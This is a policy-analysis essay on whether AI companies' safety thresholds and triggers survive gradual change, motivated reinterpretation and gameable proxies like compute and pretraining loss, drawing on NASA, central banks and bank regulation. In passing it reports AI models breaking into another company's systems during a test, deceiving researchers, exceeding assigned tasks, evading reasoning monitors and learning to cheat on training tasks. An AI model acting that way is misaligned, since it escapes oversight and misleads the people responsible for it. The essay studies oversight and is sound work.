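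Asking what finding lowered the concern can distinguish adaptation from a shifted baseline. If people have adapted, someone can name the finding and the models it covers, but if the baseline has shifted, the only answer is that the last model was nearly as capable and nothing happened. Public opinion can't settle which has occurred, because the steady level of concern in Pew's surveys fits both equally well.

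Developers sometimes notice gradual change too. OpenAI applied its stricter biology safeguards to ChatGPT agent on the explicit reasoning that several minor steps had added up. METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic even though no single model made it obvious. Both organizations noticed slow change because they had decided to add it up, which few participants in these studies had reason to do.

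### A lake that freezes or doesn't

Lake Carnegie, in Princeton, New Jersey, used to freeze hard enough for skating. An undergraduate who searched the town's newspaper archives found that skating had declined sharply over a century and that residents felt the loss, though the town had had no dramatic floods or fires. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' account of the project, explains that these findings made them wonder whether yes-or-no records make slow change easier to see.

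*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) tested this idea with two charts of a fictional town's history, one showing its winter temperatures and the other showing whether its lake had frozen each year. The researchers matched the strength of the two trends and showed each participant one chart. Among 799 people, those who saw the lake chart thought climate change had affected the town more. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61 percent of the time. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they had seen no temperatures. Data from real lakes gave similar results.

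A follow-up with 398 people suggests why. Those who saw the lake chart were more likely to perceive a sudden shift in the data, and they agreed more about when it had happened. The researchers call this an "illusion" because the underlying trend had no such shift.

Gradual evidence makes a trigger hard to set off, because no single reading clearly crosses the line. Yet a sharp line is one of the few things experiments have shown to make gradual change visible. A company that abandons thresholds because the evidence is too gradual may therefore be giving up the device that would have helped people see the change. A risk report that puts the acceleration at "just under 2, possibly above" is more accurate than a yes or a no, but it may leave its readers as unmoved as a temperature curve does.

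The experiments only partly support this. They measured how large people thought a change was, but not whether the chart would lead anyone to act. The lake also gave a new yes-or-no result every winter, whereas a trigger is usually crossed once. A single threshold can even hide change that happens before it is crossed, as when Anthropic told the public in August only that the speed-up was below a factor of 2.

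The closest AI equivalent of the lake would be a fixed list of whole tasks, with a yes or no for each model. The list could include whether the model can find and exploit a flaw in a defended network without help, and whether a novice using it can finish a particular laboratory procedure. The number of yeses would rise as models improved, and a trigger could be set at a stated number of them. Experts could keep using the underlying scores, which carry more information.

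Such a record works only while the list of tests stays the same. Google DeepMind had a good reason to write harder hacking challenges once Gemini 3 Pro had solved nearly all the old ones. But a reader who saw only the results on the new set would see a row of failures, as if AI hacking ability had declined. A developer can easily avoid this by publishing old and new results side by side and keeping the retired tests in the chart.

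### Fixed baselines and reviews that come round anyway

A fixed baseline is a comparison point that does not move when a new model comes out. Some companies have already used one. OpenAI's biology threshold, for example, compares models with the tools available in 2021. The alternative is to measure how much a model adds to what rivals' models can already do. That baseline rises with every release in the industry, so small additions can add up to a large increase in capability without any one developer having added much.

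If vaccines and secure software improve, comparisons with a fixed 2021 baseline will overstate the danger, and a company will have good reason to update the baseline. It can preserve the record by reporting both comparisons for a while and naming the finding that justified the change. Retroactive if-then commitments are also meant to set a fixed baseline, but only in hindsight.

Graders also need a fixed reference for their judgments. Levari and colleagues found that telling people to be consistent did not keep their standards steady, so written instructions to graders probably won't either. A developer could instead mix transcripts from two years ago into each new batch without telling graders which ones are old. If graders now pass transcripts that an earlier team flagged, the standard has shifted, and the developer can measure by how much.

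A *scheduled review* takes place on its date whether or not anything seems to have happened, so unlike a trigger, it doesn't depend on an indicator moving or on anyone noticing a change. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports are partly of this kind. If reviewers ask what has changed since the last review, they are again using a shifting baseline. A better question is whether they would act if the whole change since the fixed baseline had arrived in one release. If they would, the fact that it came in eight steps is no reason to do nothing.

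The review schedule has to suit the speed of change. With one doubling every four months, there would be an eightfold change between annual reviews and an increase of about 70 percent between quarterly ones. A developer whose progress speeds up would need to review more often, so it makes sense to hold a review after a set amount of progress or a set number of months, whichever comes first. A review can still become a formality, but it is more likely to change something if the reviewers must either tighten the safeguards or publish a reason for leaving them alone.

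### How to find out whether AI has a frog problem

None of the studies tested AI evaluators or regulators, but the method of Moore and colleagues could be applied to AI fairly directly. Researchers would count how much people write about a particular ability, such as voice cloning, and compare that with a separate measure of harm, such as losses to fraud. If people wrote less about the ability, they would have adapted if losses per user also fell, and their baseline would have shifted if losses did not. This method can't work for harms that haven't happened yet, including the worst ones.

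For the worst harms, an experiment would be more useful. Researchers could give professional evaluators and officials invented test results for eight successive models and ask after each one whether they would require stronger safeguards. Some participants would see the scores rise in small steps and others would see them jump, but the final model would be the same for both groups. The researchers could also vary whether they compared each model with the first or the previous one, and whether they reported scores or yes-or-no answers. Given what happened to the penny-jar study, they would need to publish their plan and data and recruit far more than 76 people.

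If the professionals demanded safeguards for the same final model equally often in every group, gradual change would be a minor problem for AI triggers, and noise and disagreement would deserve most of the attention. If they acted less often after small steps, but a fixed comparison or a list of yeses closed the gap, developers could adopt those with very little effort. If no way of presenting the evidence closed the gap, which would be the worst result, the people who watch the indicator should not also decide each time whether it has moved far enough.

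## Whether decision-makers reinterpret indicators near the threshold

People who notice that an indicator has moved may still find a reason why the agreed action isn't due. Sometimes they are right, because an indicator chosen years earlier may be a poor one. But people usually look harder for its flaws once acting on it would mean giving something up. *Motivated reinterpretation* means reading or redefining an indicator so that an unwelcome action isn't due. It doesn't require lying, since people who want to go ahead can sincerely believe in the flaws they find.

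### Four ways to defuse a trigger

Suppose forecasters expect the Russian River to crest at 36 feet, and the director of Sonoma County's emergency centre would rather not order an evacuation. The director could avoid ordering one in four ways, each similar to something a director might do in good faith.

| Route | What the director could do | What would make it honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reread the data | Dismiss the forecast as probably too high | Past forecasts ran too high by a known amount, and the director corrects all of them the same way |
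| Redefine the indicator | Rely on a gauge at another bridge | The other gauge matched the flooding better in past years |
| Move the threshold | Raise it from 36 feet to 40 | Engineers have raised the banks, so 36 feet no longer floods any homes |
| Weaken the action | Advise people to leave instead of ordering them to | In earlier floods, people left as quickly on advice as on orders |

Each honest reinterpretation relies on a fact about the river or the town that the director could have stated in a dry month, not on how inconvenient the evacuation would be.

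Of the ways to avoid a trigger, reinterpreting the data is the hardest to detect because the written rule stays the same. Noisy data make this easy to do. For example, METR's estimate of 1.9 has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so a company could defend either "below 2" or "possibly above 2" without saying anything false.

### How NASA got used to damaged seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had come to accept damage to these rings.

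The designers had assumed that hot gas would never reach the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them by about a twentieth of an inch. Tests showed that a ring could lose nearly twice as much and still seal, so the engineers treated the damage as within a safety margin. They found erosion again on later flights and came to expect it. In early 1985, during an unusually cold launch, gas blew past the first of a joint's two rings. A few months later, a first ring failed completely and gas damaged the second. NASA then placed a formal constraint on launches, but a manager waived it before every later flight, including *Challenger*'s last.

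The day before that launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. By her account, managers mostly followed the rules, documented their reasoning, and made decisions that each seemed sensible given the one before. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. If she is right, hiring honest people is not enough to prevent reinterpretation.

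This is one case, though, and people study it because it ended in disaster. Engineers working on complex machines constantly find unexpected wear and decide, usually correctly, that it is acceptable. A rule that grounded the shuttle after any damage to a ring would have stopped the flights in 1981, but similar rules for every part might have kept it from flying at all. NASA's mistake was to treat each successful flight with damaged rings as evidence that the damage was safe. The rings were not designed with any safety margin against hot gas, so a successful flight showed only that the gas had not burned through that time.

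### Two central banks and a falling unemployment rate

Central banks have given up thresholds with better results. In December 2012 the US Federal Reserve said it would keep interest rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent, provided expected inflation stayed under control. In August 2013 the Bank of England made a similar promise with a threshold of 7 percent. British unemployment was then 7.8 percent, and the Bank expected it to take about three years to reach 7 percent.

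Unemployment took about eight months to reach the Bank of England's threshold. By then the Bank had already replaced the threshold, in February 2014, with a broader judgment of spare capacity in the economy. The Federal Reserve dropped its own unemployment threshold in March 2014, when unemployment was 6.7 percent, and said it would consider a wide range of information instead.

Both banks had good reasons for the changes, although the timing, just as the threshold approached, looks suspicious. In the United States, some of the fall in unemployment reflected people who had stopped looking for work, whom official figures don't count as unemployed. In Britain, employment had grown much faster than output, so the fall in unemployment was a weaker sign of economic strength than the Bank had expected. If unemployment of 6.5 or 7 percent had been the right point to tighten, inflation should have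 risen soon afterwards, but it stayed below target in both countries through 2014 and 2015. The Federal Reserve didn't raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was 5 percent. The Bank waited until November 2017, when inflation had climbed to about 3 percent, above its 2 percent target.

Each bank had promised not to raise rates before its threshold was reached, but had not promised to raise them then. The threshold therefore worked more like a decision point than a trigger, and the banks could easily abandon it without breaking their word.

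### A trigger that the law fixed

In the 1980s, US regulators allowed many failing savings institutions to stay open by changing both the threshold and the indicator. They lowered the required capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to, from 5 percent to 3 percent of liabilities, and they let institutions calculate it under more generous accounting rules. The delay in closing them made the eventual losses larger.

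Congress responded in 1991 with a law that sorts banks into five categories by capital. As a bank drops to lower categories, regulators must restrict its growth and payments to shareholders and demand a plan to restore its capital. Once a bank's tangible capital falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to close it or take it over.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reviewed the law in 2011, after the financial crisis, and found that its triggers had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund because capital is a lagging measure. A bank's reported capital falls only after the bank recognises that borrowers won't repay, and the bank itself makes the first estimate of that. By the time capital fell below the trigger level, many banks were beyond rescue. The office suggested adding earlier signs of trouble,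 such as poor loan quality, to the triggers.

The law had made it hard for regulators to move a threshold or weaken the required action for a particular bank, but the indicator was still slow to change. Part of the delay arose because loans go bad gradually. But a bank that hopes its borrowers will recover also has a reason to report losses late, and the law did little to change that.

### Anthropic's footnote on insiders

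Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before first applying it to a released model, Claude Opus 4. The standard was supposed to make the company highly protected against most attempts to steal the model's weights. It had previously excluded only theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version also excluded theft by all "sophisticated" insiders, the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic defined them as those who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

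Anthropic's reason, given in the change log, was that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model. That was more likely to happen if somebody found a general way around the filters than if somebody stole the weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so those employees added little to the risk. For the lower AI research threshold, the danger was sabotage by the model itself, which doesn't depend on theft.

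Part of this reasoning is weak. One thief who published the weights could give everyone an unguarded model, so the number of people who might use it depends little on the number of possible thieves. The argument also didn't depend on anything new, so Anthropic could have made it in October 2024 or March 2025, when it revised the policy for other reasons. The change may still have been harmless, because many of the controls introduced with Opus 4, such as limits on how fast data could leave secure systems, also hinder insiders. But Anthropic could have kept the standard and used temporary measures, which its policy allowed if they gave the same level of assurance. Instead, it weakened the required action and described this on its website as "a minor revision, amending a footnote".

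Six weeks earlier, on March 31, the company had dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It said that dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels, so the promise added needless complexity. That is plausible, but the company would also soon have had to define those tests.

The October 2024 revision looks more like honest learning. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and published a list of its lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had forced teams to rush. Publishing the list suggests that Anthropic was not trying to hide the problem, although doubling a deadline after missing it looks bad.

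In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy, an outside critic accepted six months between full assessments for the time being. The critic objected more to the word "routinely", which left open how often Anthropic would check whether six months had passed, so the next assessment could come late. The critic also accused Anthropic of downgrading a threshold. The 2023 policy had placed a model at the next safety level if it passed more than half of certain tasks, but a later test report treated the result on five such tasks as only a "yellow line", a warning score set below the real threshold.

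An Anthropic employee replied that the company had not changed the rule. Another reader compared the texts and found that the threshold covered a whole class of tasks, and the five were only a sample, so Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy. The critic withdrew the charge and corrected it elsewhere. But the five tasks gave poor warning, because a model able to pass exactly half of all such tasks would pass two or fewer of the five about half the time. Outsiders can misjudge a company's motives, just as a company can misjudge its own rule. They settled this dispute only because the old wording was still public.

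### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, three months before it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". That limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, so the change from "medium" to "critical" was smaller than it appears. The larger change was that OpenAI could now lower its own safeguard requirements in response to a competitor's conduct.

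OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) argues that a rival's unprotected release would raise the danger for everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the new version, sets conditions for adjusting OpenAI's requirements in response. The company would first confirm that the risk had really changed, then say publicly that it was making an adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

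These conditions make the clause better than an unconditional exemption, and OpenAI wrote it before any rival had triggered it. Anthropic had adopted a similar clause the previous October. But OpenAI judges for itself whether the conditions are met, and two companies with such clauses could each cite the other's release as a reason to loosen their own rules.

### What happened at the Critical level

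The 2025 framework had a stricter rule for its highest level, Critical. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks without human help. OpenAI then had to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which it had not yet done. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic complained that the document wasn't much of a commitment because it said too little about how certain the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

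The rule came into play on August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. It listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any work on the model that did not yet meet them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development, rather than halt it, until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI could argue that the controls it listed that day supplied the missing standard, so work that met them could continue. But because the company had left the standard blank, it was writing one at the time when a strict standard would set back its work the most.

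OpenAI did give up substantial training time and computing power. In a separate incident, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. It estimated that monitoring took about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also planned to revise its framework because it needed a broader approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the rewrite came as models were reaching the framework's critical thresholds. The timing is a reason to read the new version closely, although the practices OpenAI announced with the plan were stricter than the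 old ones.

OpenAI confirmed on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra had reached the Critical level. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and flaws of "all severity levels", and a reluctant company could have argued over whether the evidence met either phrase. OpenAI had also replaced one of its tests. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public set of exercises, but the answers might have leaked into its training data, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on these than the previous model and used two unknown flaws. This change of indicator was honest, because OpenAI chose a test less likely to be contaminated and then accepted an unwelcome result.

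OpenAI applied the label against its own interest, but it also judged for itself whether it had met the label's requirements. In the same announcement, it decided that its safeguards were good enough for release, and it released the model, GPT-6 Astra, two days later. Some of the evidence was reassuring. In tests designed to tempt a model into attacking the surrounding systems, the previous model tried to do so 56 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, that Astra was better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. Monitoring that reasoning was one of the safeguards.

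### The model that OpenAI shelved

Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

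This is the best evidence in the AI cases that an unwelcome test result can stop a company. The model was close to release, its main selling point was valuable, and alignment tests are noisy enough that a determined manager could have explained the failures away. The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" also suggests a narrow miss, when reinterpretation is most tempting.

OpenAI's restraint is weaker evidence for pre-set triggers. The company had raised its standard before this result, announcing in August that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. But it hadn't published a score that a model must reach for release, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied a fixed rule or made a judgment. OpenAI also gave up less by holding back than it might have, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only weeks earlier. Mowshowitz's newsletter recorded the release of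 a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Four questions to ask about a revision

A reader who can't see a company's private discussions can still ask four things about a change to its rules:

- Did the company announce the change before it knew the result? A revision made in ignorance can't be a response to bad news.
- Would it have made the same change if the result had gone the other way? A company that discards a test as unreliable after its model crosses the line should also have been willing to discard it after the model passed.
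- Who approved the change? Approval means more from people who lose nothing if the action goes ahead.
- Does the old rule stay on record? If so, others can work out what it would have required.

| Revision | Before the result? | Likely if the result had gone the other way? | Approved by | Old rule on record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA accepts damaged rings, from 1981 | No, after each inspection | No | Managers responsible for the flights | Yes, in internal reviews |
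| Federal Reserve drops 6.5 percent, 2014 | No, unemployment was 6.7 percent | Probably not | The committee that had set it | Yes |
| Anthropic doubles its test interval, 2024 | No, after a missed deadline | Possibly, since the tests were rushed | Board, after consulting the Trust | Yes |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders, 2025 | Only eight days before the standard applied | Doubtful | Board, after consulting the Trust | Yes |
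| OpenAI adds its rival clause, 2025 | Yes | Yes | OpenAI | Yes, with a change log |

The Federal Reserve does almost as badly as NASA on the first two questions, yet its decision was probably right. Doing badly on these questions therefore doesn't prove a revision wrong, but it does show that the revision needs a better explanation. The Federal Reserve could explain what was wrong with the unemployment rate, and later inflation figures supported its explanation. NASA's engineers had test results, but the tests only measured how much damage a ring could survive and didn't explain why hot gas was reaching it.

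Google DeepMind's revision of its biology measure raises the same doubt, because it helped put Gemini 3 Pro below the alert line. The company could have settled the second question by also scoring Deep Think under the new method. But it kept the safeguards, so it gave up most of what it could have gained by revising the measure to avoid an alert.

### Outside judges, notice periods and legal force

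An outside adjudicator would address the approval question most directly. At present, when a passage of Anthropic's policy is ambiguous, the responsible scaling officer or the chief executive decides what it means, and the company aims to clarify it in the next version. The same people approve releases. An independent body could rule on such questions beforehand and publish its rulings, so that a favourable reading for one model would bind the company on the next. METR has shown that outsiders can do useful work with access to private data, but it has no authority to overrule anyone. The bank regulators had such authority and still acted late because they relied on the banks' own figures. An adjudicator would therefore need its own access to the tests.

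A notice period is less burdensome. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to publish any revision before it took effect. The 2026 version allows publication "prior to or on its effective date", so a change can apply on the day the public learns of it. If loosened rules had taken effect only after 90 days, Anthropic would have had to meet its old insider standard for Opus 4, delay the model, or defend temporary measures in public.

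With a three-month delay on rule changes, a company would have to keep following a rule it knew was wrong until the delay ended. Anthropic published four revisions between April and July 2026, each 27 to 43 days after the last, so the delay would constrain it in practice. Letting stricter rules apply immediately would remove part of the problem. For example, one of the four revisions gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews. But a company would then have a reason to describe every change as stricter or merely clarifying, so somebody independent would need to check.

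The twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 all included provisions for updating them, so none was permanently binding. Giving such policies legal force would make breaking them more expensive. Under California's Senate Bill 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks fines of up to $1 million per violation. But it may revise the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, and the law gives nobody the power to reject that justification.

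Stronger penalties might also lead companies to promise less. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal duties and keeps it separate from the Preparedness Framework, which covers its own approach and practices that go beyond the law. The separation is sensible, but it could make the more ambitious document the easier one to change. The bank-capital law partly avoided this problem because Congress set the 2 percent floor itself, though it left regulators to set the levels for the other categories. Legislators could set such a number for AI only where they had an indicator they trusted.

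If a regulator could impose only one of these remedies now, a notice period for loosening rules would be the best choice. It doesn't require a new adjudicator, and it prevents the most suspicious changes, those made days before a rule applies. It wouldn't stop decision-makers from reinterpreting the data, which only someone with access to the data can catch.

### How common the problem is

A few notable cases can't show how often companies revise their rules for bad reasons. Researchers could collect every version of the twelve policies and ask reviewers to label each change as looser, stricter or neutral, without telling them the company or the date. They could then compare the changes made in the three months before a threshold applied with those made at other times.

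A cluster of rule changes near thresholds would be weak evidence of motivated reinterpretation, because companies study a rule most closely when they are about to use it. The direction of the changes would be more informative. Corrections of ordinary mistakes should sometimes make a rule stricter. If nearly all the changes near a threshold loosened the rule, while changes at other times went both ways, motivated reinterpretation would be the most likely explanation. The first results would be rough, because there are only twelve policies and a few threshold crossings.

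Counting revisions would miss cases where people reinterpreted the data without saying so. To detect these, a developer could have two teams analyse the same test results. One team would know which answer would delay a release, and the other would see the scores under a code name. If the informed team regularly found the model further below the threshold, the difference would show how much motive affects interpretation. Developers could do this for their next few models with little extra work, and publish the difference whatever its size.

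## Whether a clear but indirect measure can replace an ambiguous one

People reinterpret capability tests because the results are ambiguous. Rule-makers can remove much of that ambiguity by tying the trigger to a *proxy*, an indirect measure that is easier to read, such as the number of calculations used to train a model or the number of days since its training ended. But a proxy usually tracks the danger less closely than a direct test does, and a limit on it gives developers a reason to change the number without changing the danger.

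*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) tries to define which of an AI company's activities count as improving its models, so that a rule could cap the computing power spent on them. Westover and Sheffield set three conditions. Restricting the activities has to slow AI progress substantially, it has to keep doing so after companies relabel their work, and reasonable experts have to mostly agree on how to apply the definition. They point out that counting everything an AI company does would meet all three. But that would also restrict safety research, so they propose a narrower definition and accept that it will sometimes count harmless work. Compute, pretraining loss and the calendar, the three main proxies in the debate in late 2026, each fail at least one of these conditions.

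### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. California's Senate Bill 53 sets its threshold for frontier models ten times higher, at 10^26. Training compute is easy to calculate from the number of chips, their speed and the training time. If 10,000 chips each do 10^15 useful operations a second, they reach 10^25 in about 12 days and 10^26 in about 116. A developer therefore knows before training starts whether a model will cross either threshold, without having to test it.

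Both laws rely on the observation that models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. In its 2025 brief, the Frontier Model Forum warned that better algorithms were weakening this link. A compute threshold could miss small models with dangerous abilities while overloading evaluators with large, harmless ones.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computation the training used and that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms. He added that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone meant the rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

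Some Claude models may still be above the line. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that "most" is consistent with the largest ones using more. Under California's law, one such model is enough to make its developer a frontier developer. But some of the law's duties, such as publishing a transparency report at release, apply model by model, so they don't cover a highly capable model below the line.

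Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, which it expects to affect it more than most of its rivals because it thinks it trains more efficiently. Lowering the threshold helps for a limited time. In the normal year that Anthropic's policy uses as an example, algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after, so a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets a little over two years of progress. In the policy's example of doubled progress, algorithms improve 27-fold in a year, and the same cut offsets about eight months.

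A lower threshold also covers more developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10^25 operations would burden smaller companies and favour rich ones. Sacks put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, but Anthropic's disclosure four days later showed that some leading models are much closer to it. The worry about small companies remains, but a revenue test can address it. California already applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

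The disclosure is a bigger problem for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, notes that one such plan treated publishing better algorithms as safe, on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need far less compute than people thought, more clusters are big enough. Compute is still a useful sign that a developer is worth looking at, but it is already out of date as the only sign, and only the companies can tell by how much.

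### Pretraining loss

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word (strictly, the next word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks such as writing code and earns rewards for success. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, at the end of the first stage:

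loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next)

A model that always gave the right word a probability of 40 percent would have a loss of 0.92, and at 50 percent the loss would be 0.69. A lower loss is better. *Perplexity* is the same measure on another scale.

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of its own models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. This is a complete trigger, and unlike most triggers, it includes a stated condition for moving on.

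overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

Unlike the tests it would replace, loss doesn't run out of hard questions, as METR's task set did with Claude Opus 4.6. It also reflects better algorithms, which a count of operations doesn't. But loss figures alone don't show where to set a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz also notes that loss hardly changed at OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Users of those models would say that AI improved in that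 time.

Anthropic replied twelve days after OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes them in full.

First, pretraining loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's evidence compares OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the kind of combined score that METR used to measure Anthropic's pace. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) gives the losses alongside the scores.

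| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Scores rose from 130 to 140 across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet with almost no change in loss.

Kaplan's next objection is that developers can easily game the measure by changing how they train, so that the loss looks worse while the model is as strong as before. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately crude example. A developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, and a single Z would make the average loss infinite. Auditors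 would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones. To find those, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out abilities the developer had hidden. Sometimes even an honest auditor couldn't tell whether a developer was cheating, for instance if the developer began training its models to predict several words at once. Measuring loss fairly therefore requires some of the expert judgment that the proxy was meant to avoid. Larsen and colleagues want a third party to adjudicate, which Pachocki's essay does not provide for.

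The last drawback is that a limit only on pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against human intentions. A model in this stage learns whatever earns the reward, and badly designed tasks reward cheating. Anthropic says it has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. 极客慢生活 also cites an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. A limit on pretraining could therefore make the average model both less capable and less trustworthy.

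Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also use the wait to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang, a stock of improvements that a company has found but not yet used. If someone stole these improvements, or the company dropped the limit, progress would jump. Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit "would be good, but less good than other pacing proposals", because even a temporary delay provides extra time and a first standard can be amended. Almost every way of slowing AI also creates an overhang, so that risk is a weak reason to reject any one method.

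Kaplan's alternative is to track loss together with the model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This set has fewer gaps than loss alone, but it brings back the ambiguity. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could place the speed-up only somewhere around two. In a separate proposal, Anthropic would publish how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power, and outside evaluators would check the figures. The division of computing power is the easiest of these to verify, though Westover and Sheffield's difficulty returns when someone has to decide which computing counts as safety work.

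### Waiting periods

A waiting period uses elapsed time as the indirect measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a general pause but wants a legally required wait to slow recursive self-improvement. A developer that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. As an experiment, Anthropic is now waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before applying it to research on making future models more capable.

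Nobody can game or misread a calendar. But a calendar trigger doesn't measure danger, so it delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one. The benefit comes from the delay and how people use it.

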